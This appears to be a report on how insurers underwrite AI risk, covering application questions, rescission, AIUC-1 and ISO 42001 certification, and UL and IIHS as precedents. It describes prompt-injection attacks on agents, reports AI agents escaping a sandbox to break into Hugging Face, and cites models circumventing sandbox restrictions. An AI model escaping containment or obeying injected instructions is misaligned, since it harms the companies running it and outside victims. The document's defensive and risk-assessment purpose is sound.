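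No major insurer seems to have published a D&O application with detailed AI questions, so the evidence comes mostly from trade articles. PropertyCasualty360's *AI Risks and D&O Insurance* (2026) describes insurers responding to AI with exclusions, higher premiums and demands for disclosures about governance. PropertyCasualty360's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that the primary insurer, which pays first when there is a claim, may ask for more data and more proof of governance. Insurers probably make some of these requests in meetings and follow-up emails that outsiders can't see. Chubb, a large insurer, suggests that risk managers ask at renewal what level of board oversight "improves underwriting outcomes", which implies that insurers don't publish their criteria.

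### Cyber

Cyber insurance pays for the consequences of attacks and data loss, such as investigating a breach, restoring systems, replacing lost income and settling claims from people whose data leaked. The detailed application forms mostly cover ordinary computer security.

The cyber insurer At-Bay published new editions of its application forms in June 2026. None of the 31 questions in its *Cyber Insurance Application* (2026) mentions AI, nor do any of the 38 in its *Technology & Cyber Insurance Application* (2026), which technology companies use to apply for both cyber and liability cover. The only mention is in the *Technology & Cyber Short Insurance Application* (2026), which lists AI-generated content as one of ten purposes an applicant can tick for its technology, alongside hardware repair and social media.

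Some older questions still reveal AI risks. At-Bay asks whether at least two employees must authorise and verify every transfer above $25,000. That control could stop a fraudster who uses AI to impersonate an executive, as one did at Arup. The control is less useful when the company's own AI agent pays the bills, because the agent could send hundreds of $5,000 payments a day without human approval and the company could still truthfully answer yes.

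### A longer list of questions

In July 2026, Trout and colleagues proposed questions about the AI system and the people responsible for it. The table compares some of these questions with the closest ones insurers already ask.

| Proposed question | Loss it could help an underwriter foresee | Nearest existing question |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system recommend actions or carry them out? | Payments, deletions or messages nobody approved | At-Bay: do two employees approve large transfers? |
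| Is it customer-facing or internal? | Customers relying on wrong answers | Philadelphia Indemnity: does the company use generative AI for original content? |
| What can the agent access? | Data leaks and damage to other companies' systems | At-Bay: do email and remote access require multi-factor authentication? |
| Does the company log tests, incidents and near misses? | Faults that have not yet harmed anyone who might sue | At-Bay: any losses above $10,000 in the last three years? |
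| Who manages AI risk, and how well do they understand it? | Poor supervision, which could lead to any of these losses | English law firm's insurer: what are staff doing with AI? |

Trout and colleagues consider questions about the responsible staff some of the most useful an underwriter can ask. They suggest checking whether those staff can explain the "rule of two". A manager may have signed a long AI policy without being able to do so. The rule limits an agent to two of three risky abilities: processing untrusted input, seeing private data, and communicating externally or making important internal changes. An agent with all three could read a malicious email, follow the instructions hidden in it and send a customer database to the attacker. Removing any one ability would stop the attack.

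Underwriters also need more than a yes when they ask whether humans review an AI's work. Trout and colleagues would ideally ask for override rates, meaning how often reviewers reject or correct that work. Suppose a company says that staff review every insurance letter its AI drafts, and the logs show 5,000 letters and no corrections. Either the AI is remarkably good or the staff are approving letters without reading them. The underwriter can find out which by reading fifty of the letters.

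Vendor contracts matter because a company may rely on AI it neither built nor controls. Chubb warns that a failure can begin with a model provider, a dataset, a cloud platform or an update. If a vendor has promised to reimburse its client's losses and can afford to do so, the insurer may pay less. The underwriter therefore needs to know who the vendors are and which losses they have agreed to cover.

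### What an answer can change

An answer can affect whether a company gets an offer, what the policy covers and how much it costs. The *AI Software Insurance Underwriting Application*, a form for AI software companies that names no insurer, tells applicants this. Some answers end the application. For instance, At-Bay won't insure gambling, adult content or cannabis businesses, however good their security is.

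Answers to questions about AI rarely seem so decisive. Suppose an accounting firm admits that an AI tool drafts tax advice and that junior staff send it out unchecked. The insurer could decline to cover the firm, exclude claims over AI-drafted advice, charge more, or keep a $2 million policy limit but pay no more than $100,000 for AI-related claims. The Legal Intelligencer reports that some professional liability insurers already exclude AI-related claims or cap them in this way. Insurers can also narrow cover through underwriting without adding an obvious exclusion, so Fenwick advises policyholders to read their application materials alongside the policy.

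Applicants who give good answers to AI questions may get better terms. The broker Gallagher says in *The Efficiency Tool That Became a Liability* that law firms able to describe structured AI governance present "a more favorable risk profile". Gallagher doesn't give a figure for any discount, and it has a commercial interest in the claim because it arranges insurance and advises on risk.

Competition between insurers probably weakens the effect of applicants' AI answers on price. PropertyCasualty360 describes D&O capacity as abundant, and an insurer that demands too much paperwork can lose the client to one that doesn't. But an answer that made no difference to the premium could still determine whether the insurer pays a claim. Frank Maher, a partner at Keystone Law, told the Law Gazette that lower premiums may lead insurers to examine claims more closely as their margins shrink. He advises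 firms to read the declarations they are signing.

### Wrong answers and rescission

An insurer that relied on a false answer may be able to rescind the policy, which means cancelling it from the start. The company then loses cover for every claim that year, including those unrelated to the false answer. At-Bay's forms allow rescission for "any misrepresentation, omission, concealment or otherwise", and the signed application becomes part of the policy. In Admiral Insurance's *AdmiralPro Delta TEC Professional Liability Application* (2023), applicants agree that their answers are accurate, complete and material to the insurer's decision, which makes it harder to argue later that a wrong answer didn't matter.

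In the best-known recent example, the American insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an Illinois electronics manufacturer, in federal court in July 2022 to rescind the manufacturer's policy. The company had stated in its application that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. After a ransomware attack that May, Travelers concluded that the company had protected only its firewall this way. The two sides agreed to rescission within about two months, so no judge decided how wrong an answer has to be to justify it.

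The phrasing of a question can change an applicant's answer. At-Bay currently asks applicants which of five security controls they use, including multi-factor authentication. Two other questions ask whether they enforce it on *all* email access and *all* remote access. A company that used multi-factor authentication only on its firewall could honestly tick it in the first question, but would have to answer no about email.

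AI questions mostly lack this precision. Suppose a law firm answers yes when asked whether lawyers check AI output, because its written policy requires them to. Eight months later an associate skips the check and files a brief citing four invented cases, and the client sues. The firm could argue that it described its policy accurately, and the insurer could argue that it had asked what lawyers actually do. The questions "Does your written policy require a lawyer to check every citation?" and "Did a lawyer check every citation in the last 12 months?" would have produced different answers.

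English law is often more lenient about honest mistakes. Under the Insurance Act 2015, a business must give insurers a fair presentation of its risk. Marsh's *2026 Solicitors Proposal Form* (2026) is partly meant to help firms meet this duty. If a misstatement was neither deliberate nor reckless, and the insurer would have charged more if it had known the truth, the Act generally lets it reduce the claim payment in proportion to the premium shortfall. A company that paid $6,000 when it should have paid $10,000 would recover 60 percent of its claim.

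### Where the forms fall short

Many companies don't know the correct answers to insurers' AI questions. Philadelphia Indemnity left "AI" undefined, according to Law360, so applicants had to decide whether a spam filter or a sales forecast counted. The risk managers completing the forms might not know which AI tools other departments use. Hera Indemnity's *Proposal Form for Solicitors* (2025) requires the person completing it to make all necessary enquiries of colleagues, including employees, but employees might not mention unauthorised tools. Hunton's *The AI Impact on D&O Insurance* claims that companies find one or two unauthorised AI tools for every one they bought, and that two-thirds of employees use personal AI accounts. It gives little indication of where those figures come from, but even half as much hidden use would make many companies' AI inventories wrong.

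Law360 recommends agreeing with the insurer on a definition of AI and attaching it to the application. A company should also ask its vendors what AI they use and say so if it couldn't find out. These steps protect the policyholder against rescission and give the underwriter a more accurate picture of the risk.

Companies with very different risks can give the same answer to a yes-or-no question. The form for AI software companies asks in a single question whether the applicant develops its own models, adapts other people's models or relies on models that others host, so nearly every AI company would say yes. Miller's *Solicitors PII Proposal Form* partly avoids this problem by recommending that firms explain every negative answer and how they manage the risk.

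The forms also go out of date soon after signing. A company might use an AI assistant only for internal notes in January and let it answer customers in April. At-Bay requires applicants to report changes that occur before the policy starts. Its *Cyber Renewal Insurance Application* (2025) asks about material changes to the business and changes to earlier answers about network security or risk controls. If the earlier form had no AI question, the company may not think the assistant's new use is worth reporting. Admiral asks policyholders to report material changes to their operations during the year, but it is hard to know whether a new AI model counts.

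Trout and colleagues consider questionnaires insufficient for AI and want regular technical tests as well. Trout's employer, AIUC, sells such tests. They note that nearly half of surveyed Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The two surveys asked different people different questions, and "adequate" is a lower standard than "mature". Still, underwriters who rely mainly on what clients tell them are likely to be somewhat overconfident.

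At-Bay's June 2026 forms still rely largely on yes-or-no answers and a signature. *The AI Insurance Application Playbook* (Sneider, 2026) therefore seems to exaggerate when it declares that "self-attestation is dead" and that insurers now demand screenshots, logs and proof of tested controls.

### Cyber underwriting after the Hugging Face attack

At-Bay issued its new forms in June 2026. The next month, AI agents developed by OpenAI escaped from their testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. It is not clear how many cyber insurers have revised their forms since the break-in.

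The existing questions are still useful for potential victims despite the attack, because strong authentication, monitoring and offline backups help whether the intruder is a person or a program. A typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access regardless of who or what is responsible, according to *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) by the law firm Stewarts. Few cyber insurers have adopted exclusions for such losses, and Stewarts expects brokers and policyholders to resist strongly if more try.

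The forms leave a much larger gap for the company that runs the agent. Stewarts points out that the company's own cyber policy won't automatically cover harm to outsiders. Its errors and omissions policy might, but the victim would usually have to show that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, contain or respond to the attack. An underwriter would therefore want to know how the company confines its agents, who can shut them down, and how quickly staff would notice an escape. At-Bay's June forms include no questions about these, even though the technology version is for companies that might build such agents.

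Some insurers have begun to change how they underwrite or cover AI in cyber policies. Before the attack, Westfield was already asking about models and checks, and Axa XL had added an optional extension for AI risks to its cyber insurance in October 2025, according to Business Insurance. Cowbell's AI policy, due in January 2027, goes further by scoring monitoring, authority and controls.

Even good questions about containment would need follow-up tests. Before July, OpenAI could have truthfully told an insurer that it kept the agents in a sandbox. Bloomberg Law reports Anthropic has told investors that models have been seen "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions".

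## Certification standards for AI agents and what a certificate shows

An insurer that doubts an applicant's answers can run its own tests on the AI system, or it can rely on a certificate from an outside body that has examined the company or its product. The applicant usually pays for the certificate and can show the same one to several insurers. How much an underwriter learns from it depends on what the outside body examined and how.

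### Certifying a company or a product

Some certificates concern how a company manages AI. The best-known standard for this is ISO 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2023. (This ISO is unrelated to the Insurance Services Office, which wrote the AI exclusions.) *AARC 360 Earns ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification Body Status* (2026), an announcement by the audit firm AARC-360, describes the standard as requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks an organisation uses to govern its AI. An auditor might confirm that a bank has put someone in charge of AI risk, reviews each new system before launch and keeps a record of failures. Two banks could both pass even if one's chatbot got 1 percent of its answers wrong and the other's got 10 percent.

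AIUC-1, which AIUC launched in 2025, applies to individual agents. *What is AIUC-1* (2026), by Schellman, the first accounting firm to audit against the standard, describes it as operating "at the use-case level". An underwriter would learn little about a bank's fraud detector from a certificate for its mortgage chatbot, but the certificate would be based partly on attempts to make the chatbot fail.

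Product and management standards overlap. AIUC-1 also requires approval procedures and plans for AI failures, and ISO 42001 requires organisations to decide how they will check their systems. Some companies hold both certificates, including UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, and Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI tools to auditors. Insurers can probably learn more from a management certificate about the AI systems a company will adopt during the policy year, and more from a product certificate about the agent most likely to cause a claim today.

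### How a company earns an AIUC-1 certificate

Suppose a software company sells online retailers an agent that answers customers' questions and issues refunds. The company first chooses which of its agents to certify. Schellman says companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, such as those that make the most decisions on their own or have access to the most sensitive data.

AIUC then compares the company's policies, technical documents, safeguards and test procedures with the standard. It might find, for example, that the company has no written plan for shutting the agent down. AIUC also helps the company fix any gaps.

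Next, AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of scenarios based on real incidents. For example, a customer message might contain a hidden instruction to refund every order, which is called prompt injection. Others are designed to make the agent invent facts, leak data, misuse its tools or produce harmful content.

An accredited auditor then checks the company's evidence. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that does this work, says the auditor examines the agent's production code, configuration and logs. Under the arrangement Schellman (2026) announced in February, AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects evidence and writes the report. UiPath and Fieldguide describe their certifications as "conducted by Schellman", which could lead an underwriter to think that Schellman also ran the technical tests.

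Schellman estimates that the whole process takes most organisations four to eight weeks. AIUC then retests the agent every quarter, and an annual review covers the company's operational, legal and technical controls. AIUC has a conflict of interest because it helps the company prepare, tests the agent, issues the certificate and sells insurance that depends on it.

The standard groups its controls into six domains, which Schellman summarises roughly as follows:

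- Data and privacy: customer data policies, access controls and protection against leaks or unauthorised training
- Security: adversarial testing, access controls and defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking
- Safety: outside testing, monitoring and human review of harmful output
- Reliability: tests and safeguards against hallucinations and unauthorised use of tools
- Accountability: named owners, approval procedures, failure plans and checks on vendors
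- Society: guardrails against cyberattacks, misuse and threats to national security

The number of tests a company reports for its agents means little by itself. UiPath reports more than 2,000 scenarios across a suite of products but doesn't say how many its agents failed. If one agent passed all 2,000 scenarios, its true failure rate on similar scenarios would probably be below 0.15 percent. If it failed 40, the rate would be about 2 percent. Neither rate would measure how often the agent errs with ordinary customers, who are mostly not trying to trick it. An insurer would need a performance evaluation to estimate that. These attacks are closer to red teaming, a structured attempt to make a system fail.

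### How the hallucination control works

Control D001, in the reliability domain, covers hallucinations. It prescribes safeguards such as groundedness filters and user-visible citations, and AIUC won't certify an agent that fails external hallucination tests, according to Trout and colleagues.

A groundedness filter compares each answer with a trusted source before the customer sees it. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes Amazon's version, which scores each answer on how well the source supports it and on how well it addresses the question. The company using the filter sets a minimum for each score, and the filter blocks any answer that falls below either one.

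Suppose a retailer accepts returns for 30 days, and its agent drafts a reply that promises 90. The filter compares the reply with the returns policy and gives it a grounding score of 0.2. The minimum is 0.7, so the filter blocks the reply, and the software might send the question to an employee instead. Raising the minimum to 0.9 would stop more invented answers, but it would probably also block more correct ones, which annoys customers and adds work for staff.

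The filter can't detect a mistake in the source document. If the retailer shortens its return period to 14 days and nobody updates the document, an answer that promises 30 days will still get a high score. Filtering answers also doesn't prevent wrong actions, such as refunding the same order twice. A separate control, D003, restricts unsafe use of tools. Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Reliability Controls*, a vendor's template for meeting both controls, treats blocking consequential actions that no human has approved as part of D003.

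An auditor can confirm that a filter exists without learning whether it works. Prediction Guard's *AI grounding verification*, by a company that sells such filters, quotes part D001.1 of the standard as requiring "code or configuration showing groundedness validation". A filter with a minimum score of 0.1 would also appear in the code, although it would block almost nothing. Trout and colleagues compare this to checking whether a car has brakes rather than whether it stops within a certain distance. AIUC's tests are supposed to measure how well safeguards work, so their results are more useful to an underwriter than the configuration file.

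### AIUC-1 and three other standards

Two other schemes often appear beside ISO 42001 and AIUC-1. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance, and companies can't be certified against it. STAR for AI is a programme of the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes secure computing. It uses a catalogue of security measures called the AI Controls Matrix, and participating companies list their security and privacy controls in a public registry. The table follows Trout and colleagues' comparison.

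| Standard | Issuer | Revision | Must a system reach a test score? | Treatment of hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | International Organization for Standardization | Every few years, probably five | No; requires testing but sets no pass mark | No mention; organisations must define and document how they check systems |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | US government agency | Every few years | No; recommends testing | Names them as a risk and recommends safeguards |
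| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance | Unknown | No; requires testing but sets no pass mark | No dedicated control; a general control on checking output covers them |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | Quarterly | Yes | Dedicated controls that require safeguards and tests |

AIUC staff wrote part of this comparison. Trout and colleagues disclose that three authors, including the lead author, work for AIUC, although the author list shows four. They say they judged every standard on the same points, used only the published texts and noted AIUC-1's disadvantages. The other authors reviewed the comparison for accuracy and fairness but took no position on which standard is better.

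The basic descriptions seem sound. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive with no evident stake in AIUC, also describes ISO 42001 as certifying a management system and the NIST framework as guidance without a certificate. The entry on ISO 42001 and hallucinations is plausible too, since that standard applies to all machine learning, including product recommenders that do not generate text.

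It is harder to confirm from outside that AIUC-1 requires a passing score. The announcements by Schellman, UiPath, Fieldguide and the Cloud Security Alliance mention testing, but none gives a pass mark. A required score could mean resisting 99 percent of attacks or 80 percent, and agents held to those two scores would be very different risks to insure.

The comparison also omits who approves the auditors, where AIUC-1 does worse than ISO 42001. ANAB, an American accreditation body, approves firms that certify companies against ISO 42001 and granted its first such accreditation in September 2024, according to Sensiba. AIUC approves AIUC-1's auditors itself. Sensiba received full accreditation in November 2026 after AIUC watched it audit Cresta, which makes AI for customer service. Coalfire (2026), a cybersecurity firm, announced provisional accreditation in May. Zeltser concludes that AIUC-1's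 claim to be a "standard" rests on AIUC's own authority.

AIUC has gained support from established institutions. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) began to let companies in its registry display an AIUC-1 trustmark, though it also contributes to the standard and so isn't neutral. In October the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) partnered with AIUC on what they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The offering combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the AICPA's widely used report on a service provider's general controls (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). Two weeks after the announcement, Sensiba still named AIUC as the accrediting body.

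Frequent revision helps AIUC-1 keep up with new attacks, but it makes certificates harder to compare. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that the January 2026 edition clarified existing requirements and added controls for voice agents. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* counts 49 controls in that edition, while Zeltser counts more than 50 in the standard. The second-quarter update focused on agents' permissions, third-party risk and the security of MCP, a common way to connect agents to tools, according to an anonymous wiki page titled *AIUC-1*. If AIUC has kept to its schedule, it has published at least one more edition since. An underwriter comparing two certified agents therefore needs to know which edition each one met. The wiki page recommends counting only a certificate against the most recent edition.

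### What an underwriter gains

An insurer could use certification as a minimum bar, offering a quick quote to applicants with certified agents and sending the rest to a specialist or refusing them. For now, an insurer that refused uncertified applicants would have few clients. UiPath announced that it was the first company in enterprise automation to be certified, and Fieldguide that it was the first certified AI platform for audit and advisory work. As late as November 2026, BlackLine claimed to be the first among "agentic financial operations" platforms (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers reward any robust standard for now, and suggest that reinsurers might eventually make certain standards a condition of insurability.

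Certification can also give underwriters documents they would otherwise have to request. The refund agent's audit might list the agent's tools and data, name the manager responsible for it, and include logs and test results. Several of these items cover questions that Trout and colleagues want on insurance applications, and someone other than the applicant has checked them.

The insurer may also gain a contract term that lets it refuse a claim if the certification lapses. Trout and colleagues point to cyber insurance, where a company that falsely says it holds ISO 27001, a certificate for information security, or lets it lapse can face a dispute over cover. Suppose a policy requires the refund agent to stay certified. The software company skips its July retest and loses its certificate, and in September the agent pays out $400,000 in wrong refunds. The insurer can prove the lapse with a single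 document, whereas it might need months to prove that employees had stopped reviewing the agent's work.

Such a term is less attractive to the buyer, who could lose cover over a late form unrelated to the refunds. In English law, the Insurance Act 2015 generally stops an insurer from relying on a breach that could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred. American buyers would depend more on the policy wording and state law. It isn't clear how many AI policies contain such a term.

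A certificate can help a liability insurer defend its client in court, although Trout and colleagues think it will almost never decide a case by itself. American courts often judge negligence by weighing the cost of a precaution against the expected loss it would prevent, an approach known as the Hand formula. If a groundedness filter costs $20,000 a year and lowers the chance of a $500,000 loss by 10 percentage points, it prevents an expected loss of $50,000, and a company without it might look negligent. A certified company's file would show that it had installed the filter and when.

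The file would be more useful if it followed the NIST framework. Trout and colleagues expect American courts to look to it rather than ISO 42001, because they have preferred NIST's free guidance to ISO 27001 in cybersecurity cases. AIUC-1 and STAR for AI both map their requirements to the NIST framework and ISO 42001.

### Which agent, and what evidence

Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". The vendor decides what counts as an agent, which one to certify, and which tools, data and setting the audit covers. The vendor also chooses its auditor. According to the wiki page, AIUC added a scoping questionnaire in early 2026, which should make the vendor's choices easier to see, but the vendor still makes them.

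Suppose the software company has a second agent that can change its customers' databases. The company seeks certification only for the refund agent, which needs human approval for large payments and will probably pass, and then puts the AIUC-1 logo on its home page. An insurer that covers the whole company and sees only the logo might lower the price for both agents, although the database agent is untested and could cause far larger losses. The insurer could instead cover only the certified agent, or charge for the database agent as if the company had no certificate.

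Announcements can leave a certificate's scope vague even when they name products. UiPath names Intelligent Extraction Processing, Agents and Autopilot, but introduces them with "including", so a reader can't tell whether the tests covered other products. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

AIUC-1 also has no controls for the cloud or model providers an agent depends on, according to Trout and colleagues. An auditor can check that a vendor assessed its model provider, but an insurer learns little about the model from that check. Certification therefore does not remove accumulation risk, and an insurer with many certified clients still has to count how many depend on each provider.

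A vendor can meet some requirements with documents alone. Zeltser identifies these in the safety and society domains, where the controls involve more judgement, though Schellman says the safety domain also includes outside testing. Relying on documents is a particular concern in the society domain after July's attack on Hugging Face, because that domain contains the guardrails against cyberattacks. An underwriter would learn more from a test that gave the agent a reason and an opportunity to leave its sandbox, and from the logs of what it did.

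Zeltser warns that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a company certified in January could replace its agent's model in March and still display the certificate in April. He advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest. An underwriter should also ask which model version AIUC tested and whether the company still uses it.

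## Underwriters Laboratories and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety

American insurers have twice paid for an organisation to test products whose failures they would have to cover. In 1894 fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests electrical equipment and many other products. In 1959 car insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. AIUC's staff cite both as models for insurers of AI, including in Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*.

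### How a fire insurers' laboratory became UL

The 1893 World's Fair in Chicago used more than 100,000 electric bulbs when electrical wiring was new and often dangerous. The city's fire insurers asked William Henry Merrill, a young electrical inspector, for help. Wernick's *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc* describes repeated fires at the fair, while UL Research Institutes' *Our History* says there was no major electrical fire. Either way, the insurers were worried enough to pay for more testing. Merrill opened a laboratory above a fire patrol station with two employees and $350 of equipment, and two regional associations of fire insurers supported it.

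In March 1894 Merrill ran his first test, on asbestos paper that its manufacturer claimed would neither absorb water nor burn. He reported that the paper resisted fire but absorbed water, which made it unsuitable as insulation. In 1898 the laboratory published its first list of approved fittings and devices, and manufacturers could put the laboratory's label on those products. An insurer's inspector could then look for the label instead of judging every switch in a building.

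The laboratory incorporated in 1901 with a new sponsor, the National Board of Fire Underwriters. Its charter let it sign contracts with manufacturers about recommending their products to insurers. From 1905 Merrill also sent inspectors to the factories, because a good laboratory sample proves little about the units made a year later. By 1907 UL had inspectors in 67 cities.

Insurers stopped funding UL directly in 1916, when manufacturers' testing fees covered its costs. UL then depended on the companies whose products it judged, but it was still willing to fail those products. Electric irons became popular after 1912, and the early models often started fires. UL did not list an electric iron until 1926, according to Wernick. UL reincorporated as a nonprofit in 1936. In 2000 it announced panels of consumer groups, manufacturers, trade associations and regulators that would vote on its standards.

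### From a voluntary mark to the electrical code

No law required manufacturers to get the UL mark, but electrical goods became hard to sell without it. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers came to treat the mark as a test of insurability, and retailers and wholesale buyers looked for it too.

Building codes then gave the mark some legal weight. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which fire insurers founded in 1896, writes the National Electrical Code. The code has legal force only where a state or local government adopts it, but most do. It requires some products to be listed by an approved testing organisation, such as UL. A builder who ignores this requirement can fail an inspection, even though no legislature voted on UL's standards.

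CSIS considers it a legitimate concern that private bodies set public safety standards without democratic accountability or any duty to consider interests beyond their own losses. It responds that federal legislation has often been politically impossible or outdated by the time it passed. The electrical code is a partial compromise, because private experts draft it and elected governments decide whether to adopt it.

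### What the arc-fault breaker shows

Trout and colleagues use the arc-fault breaker as their example of a UL standard that saves lives. An ordinary circuit breaker cuts the power when too much current flows. But a frayed cord, or a nail through a cable, can create an electric arc at several thousand degrees without drawing enough current to trip it. An arc-fault breaker monitors current and voltage, and cuts the power when their pattern looks like a dangerous arc.

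By one account, UL introduced UL 1699, its standard for arc-fault circuit breakers, in late 1996, and the electrical code required the breakers in 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019.

*Arc-Fault Circuit Interrupters* (Dini, 2001), written by a UL engineer defending the breakers against critics, dates UL's research report to March 1996 and its standard to February 1999. The 1999 National Electrical Code included a requirement to install the breakers, but it took effect only on 1 January 2002, according to *Evolution of AFCIs and the NEC* (Bremer, 2006). At first it covered only bedroom circuits in new homes.

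Most of the fall came early. The table uses NFPA estimates that ASHI (2024), an association of home inspectors, attached to a statement about Rhode Island's rules.

| Year | Home fires involving electrical failure | Progress of the arc-fault breaker |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 63,400 | UL research report |
| 1998 | 57,900 | On sale, but no published UL standard |
| 1999 | 46,000 | UL publishes the standard; the code adds the requirement |
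| 2002 | 54,300 | Requirement takes effect for bedrooms in new homes |
| 2016 | 45,300 | Code covers most living areas of new homes |

The estimate fell by 17,400 between 1996 and 1999, before the code required any home to have the breakers. That is the entire decline that Trout and colleagues report up to 2019. Some of the fall probably reflects a change in record-keeping. Fire departments began moving to a new reporting system in 1999, and the NFPA warns that its estimates for 1999 to 2001 are highly uncertain. Hall (2008) wrote in *Home Structure Fires Involving Electrical Distribution or Lighting Equipment* that the NFPA's analysts "remain skeptical" of similarly sharp falls in the narrower category he studied.

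A fairer comparison starts in 2002. From then until 2016, the annual estimate fell by 9,000 fires. If by 2016 the breakers protected 15 percent of homes and prevented half of the electrical fires in them, and those homes would otherwise have had as many fires as the rest, the national total would have fallen by 7.5 percent, or about 4,100 fires. That is less than half of the decline, even on generous assumptions. They are generous partly because newer wiring probably causes fewer fires anyway.

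All home fires also fell by about half between 1980 and 2018, from 734,000 to 363,000, according to The Big Red Guide. Electrical-failure fires fell by only 40 percent between 1980 and 2016, so whatever made homes safer in general could account for much of that drop. The US Fire Administration, which uses a narrower count, found a 2 percent rise in electrical fires between 2011 and 2020, according to the flame-retardant trade group pinfa.

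The US Consumer Product Safety Commission forecast that the breakers could prevent at least half of electrical fires, a figure that is often repeated. *Electrical Fires and Arc-Fault Circuit Interrupter Protection* (2017), a brief by the Insurance Institute for Business & Home Safety (IBHS), repeats it in support of the code and puts the extra cost at $400 to $470 for a typical new home. Dini accepted that the breakers would not necessarily stop fires from overheated wires, and he did not dispute critics' claim that they would miss some dangerous arcs.

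Arc-fault breakers have probably prevented some fires, but national fire totals can't show how many. Comparing similar homes built shortly before and after a state adopted the rule requiring them would be a much better test.

### How IIHS tests cars

Insurers still fund IIHS, but no longer fund UL. According to IIHS (2026), its member companies gave it $600 million between 1999 and 2024, or about $23 million a year. That is probably around 0.01% of American car insurers' annual premiums. Carmakers would have less reason to fund it, because most of their vehicles do badly when IIHS introduces a new test.

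IIHS introduced its first crash rating in 1995. The test simulates two identical cars meeting head-on at just under 40 miles per hour, with 40 percent of their widths overlapping. IIHS added a side-impact test in 2003, a roof-strength test in 2009, and a "small overlap" test in 2012, in which only 25 percent of the car's width takes the impact. For the small overlap rating, engineers measure how far the structure pushes into the cabin and the forces on a dummy, and judge how well the belts and airbags controlled the dummy's movement. They rate the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor, and IIHS publishes the result.

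The Highway Loss Data Institute, a sister organisation of IIHS, compiles claims data from car insurers. It also maintains software that decodes vehicle identification numbers, which identify a car's make, model and year. Researchers need this software to match a crash record to the exact design that IIHS tested.

Carmakers responded quickly to the ratings. When the small overlap programme began, about 10 percent of the cars tested earned a good rating and 40 percent were rated poor, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits*. Virtually every car now earns a good rating. In the side test, the share of tested designs rated good rose from about a third in the first two years to 78 percent by 2011, Automotive Fleet reports.

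Once nearly every car does well, a test no longer separates safer cars from more dangerous ones, so IIHS makes it harder or drops it. It toughened the side test in 2021 and began measuring protection for back-seat passengers in the original frontal test in 2022. It ended the roof test in 2022 after the federal government adopted similar requirements. The small overlap test at first covered only the driver's side, so a carmaker could earn a good rating by strengthening just that side until IIHS began testing the passenger's side in 2017.

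### Whether crash ratings predict deaths

Researchers at IIHS have compared its ratings with road deaths several times, and they found the largest effect in a 2011 study of side impacts. Drivers of good-rated cars were 70 percent less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of poor-rated ones, according to Work Truck's *Vehicles With Good Side-Impact Safety Ratings Reduce Driver Risk* (2011). The researchers used federal crash data from 2000 to 2009 and adjusted for drivers' age and gender. They included only IIHS-rated cars with standard side airbags for the head and torso, so that airbags alone could not explain the result.

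The small overlap ratings had a much weaker relationship with deaths. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* controlled for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash. It found that drivers of good-rated cars were 12 percent less likely to die in a frontal impact than drivers of poor-rated cars. The reduction was 11 percent for acceptable cars and 5 percent for marginal ones, though the 5 percent reduction was not statistically significant. The effect may look small partly because the study counted deaths in all frontal impacts, while the test represents only one kind.

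Ratings from the original frontal test were also an uneven guide to driver deaths. In *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005), better-rated cars tended to have lower driver death rates, but not in every vehicle group, and the differences weren't always statistically significant. Cars rated acceptable or marginal did not always fall between those rated good and poor. An insurer could therefore rely much more on the gap between the top and bottom ratings than on the steps between them.

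Even an accurate crash rating leaves out much of the risk, because a crash test measures what happens to the driver in a collision but not how likely the driver is to have one. IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines* attributes some of the differences in death rates between models to how and where people drive them. Sports cars have higher death rates than ordinary cars, and wagons have lower ones.

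IIHS researchers estimate that the programme saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. They compared death rates for good-rated and lower-rated cars, then calculated how many more people would have died if the share of good ratings had never risen. This method attributes every improvement in the ratings to the tests. Carmakers would probably have made some of the changes anyway because of federal rules, lawsuits and competition, so the true number is likely to be lower.

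IIHS values those lives at $538 billion and reports a nearly 900-fold return on its insurers' $600 million. That ratio leaves out what carmakers spent on stronger cars and counts benefits to society, most of which insurers never receive. But even if the tests caused only a tenth of the estimated reduction, they would have saved more than 4,800 lives for about $125,000 each in insurer funding.

### Which of these conditions AI meets

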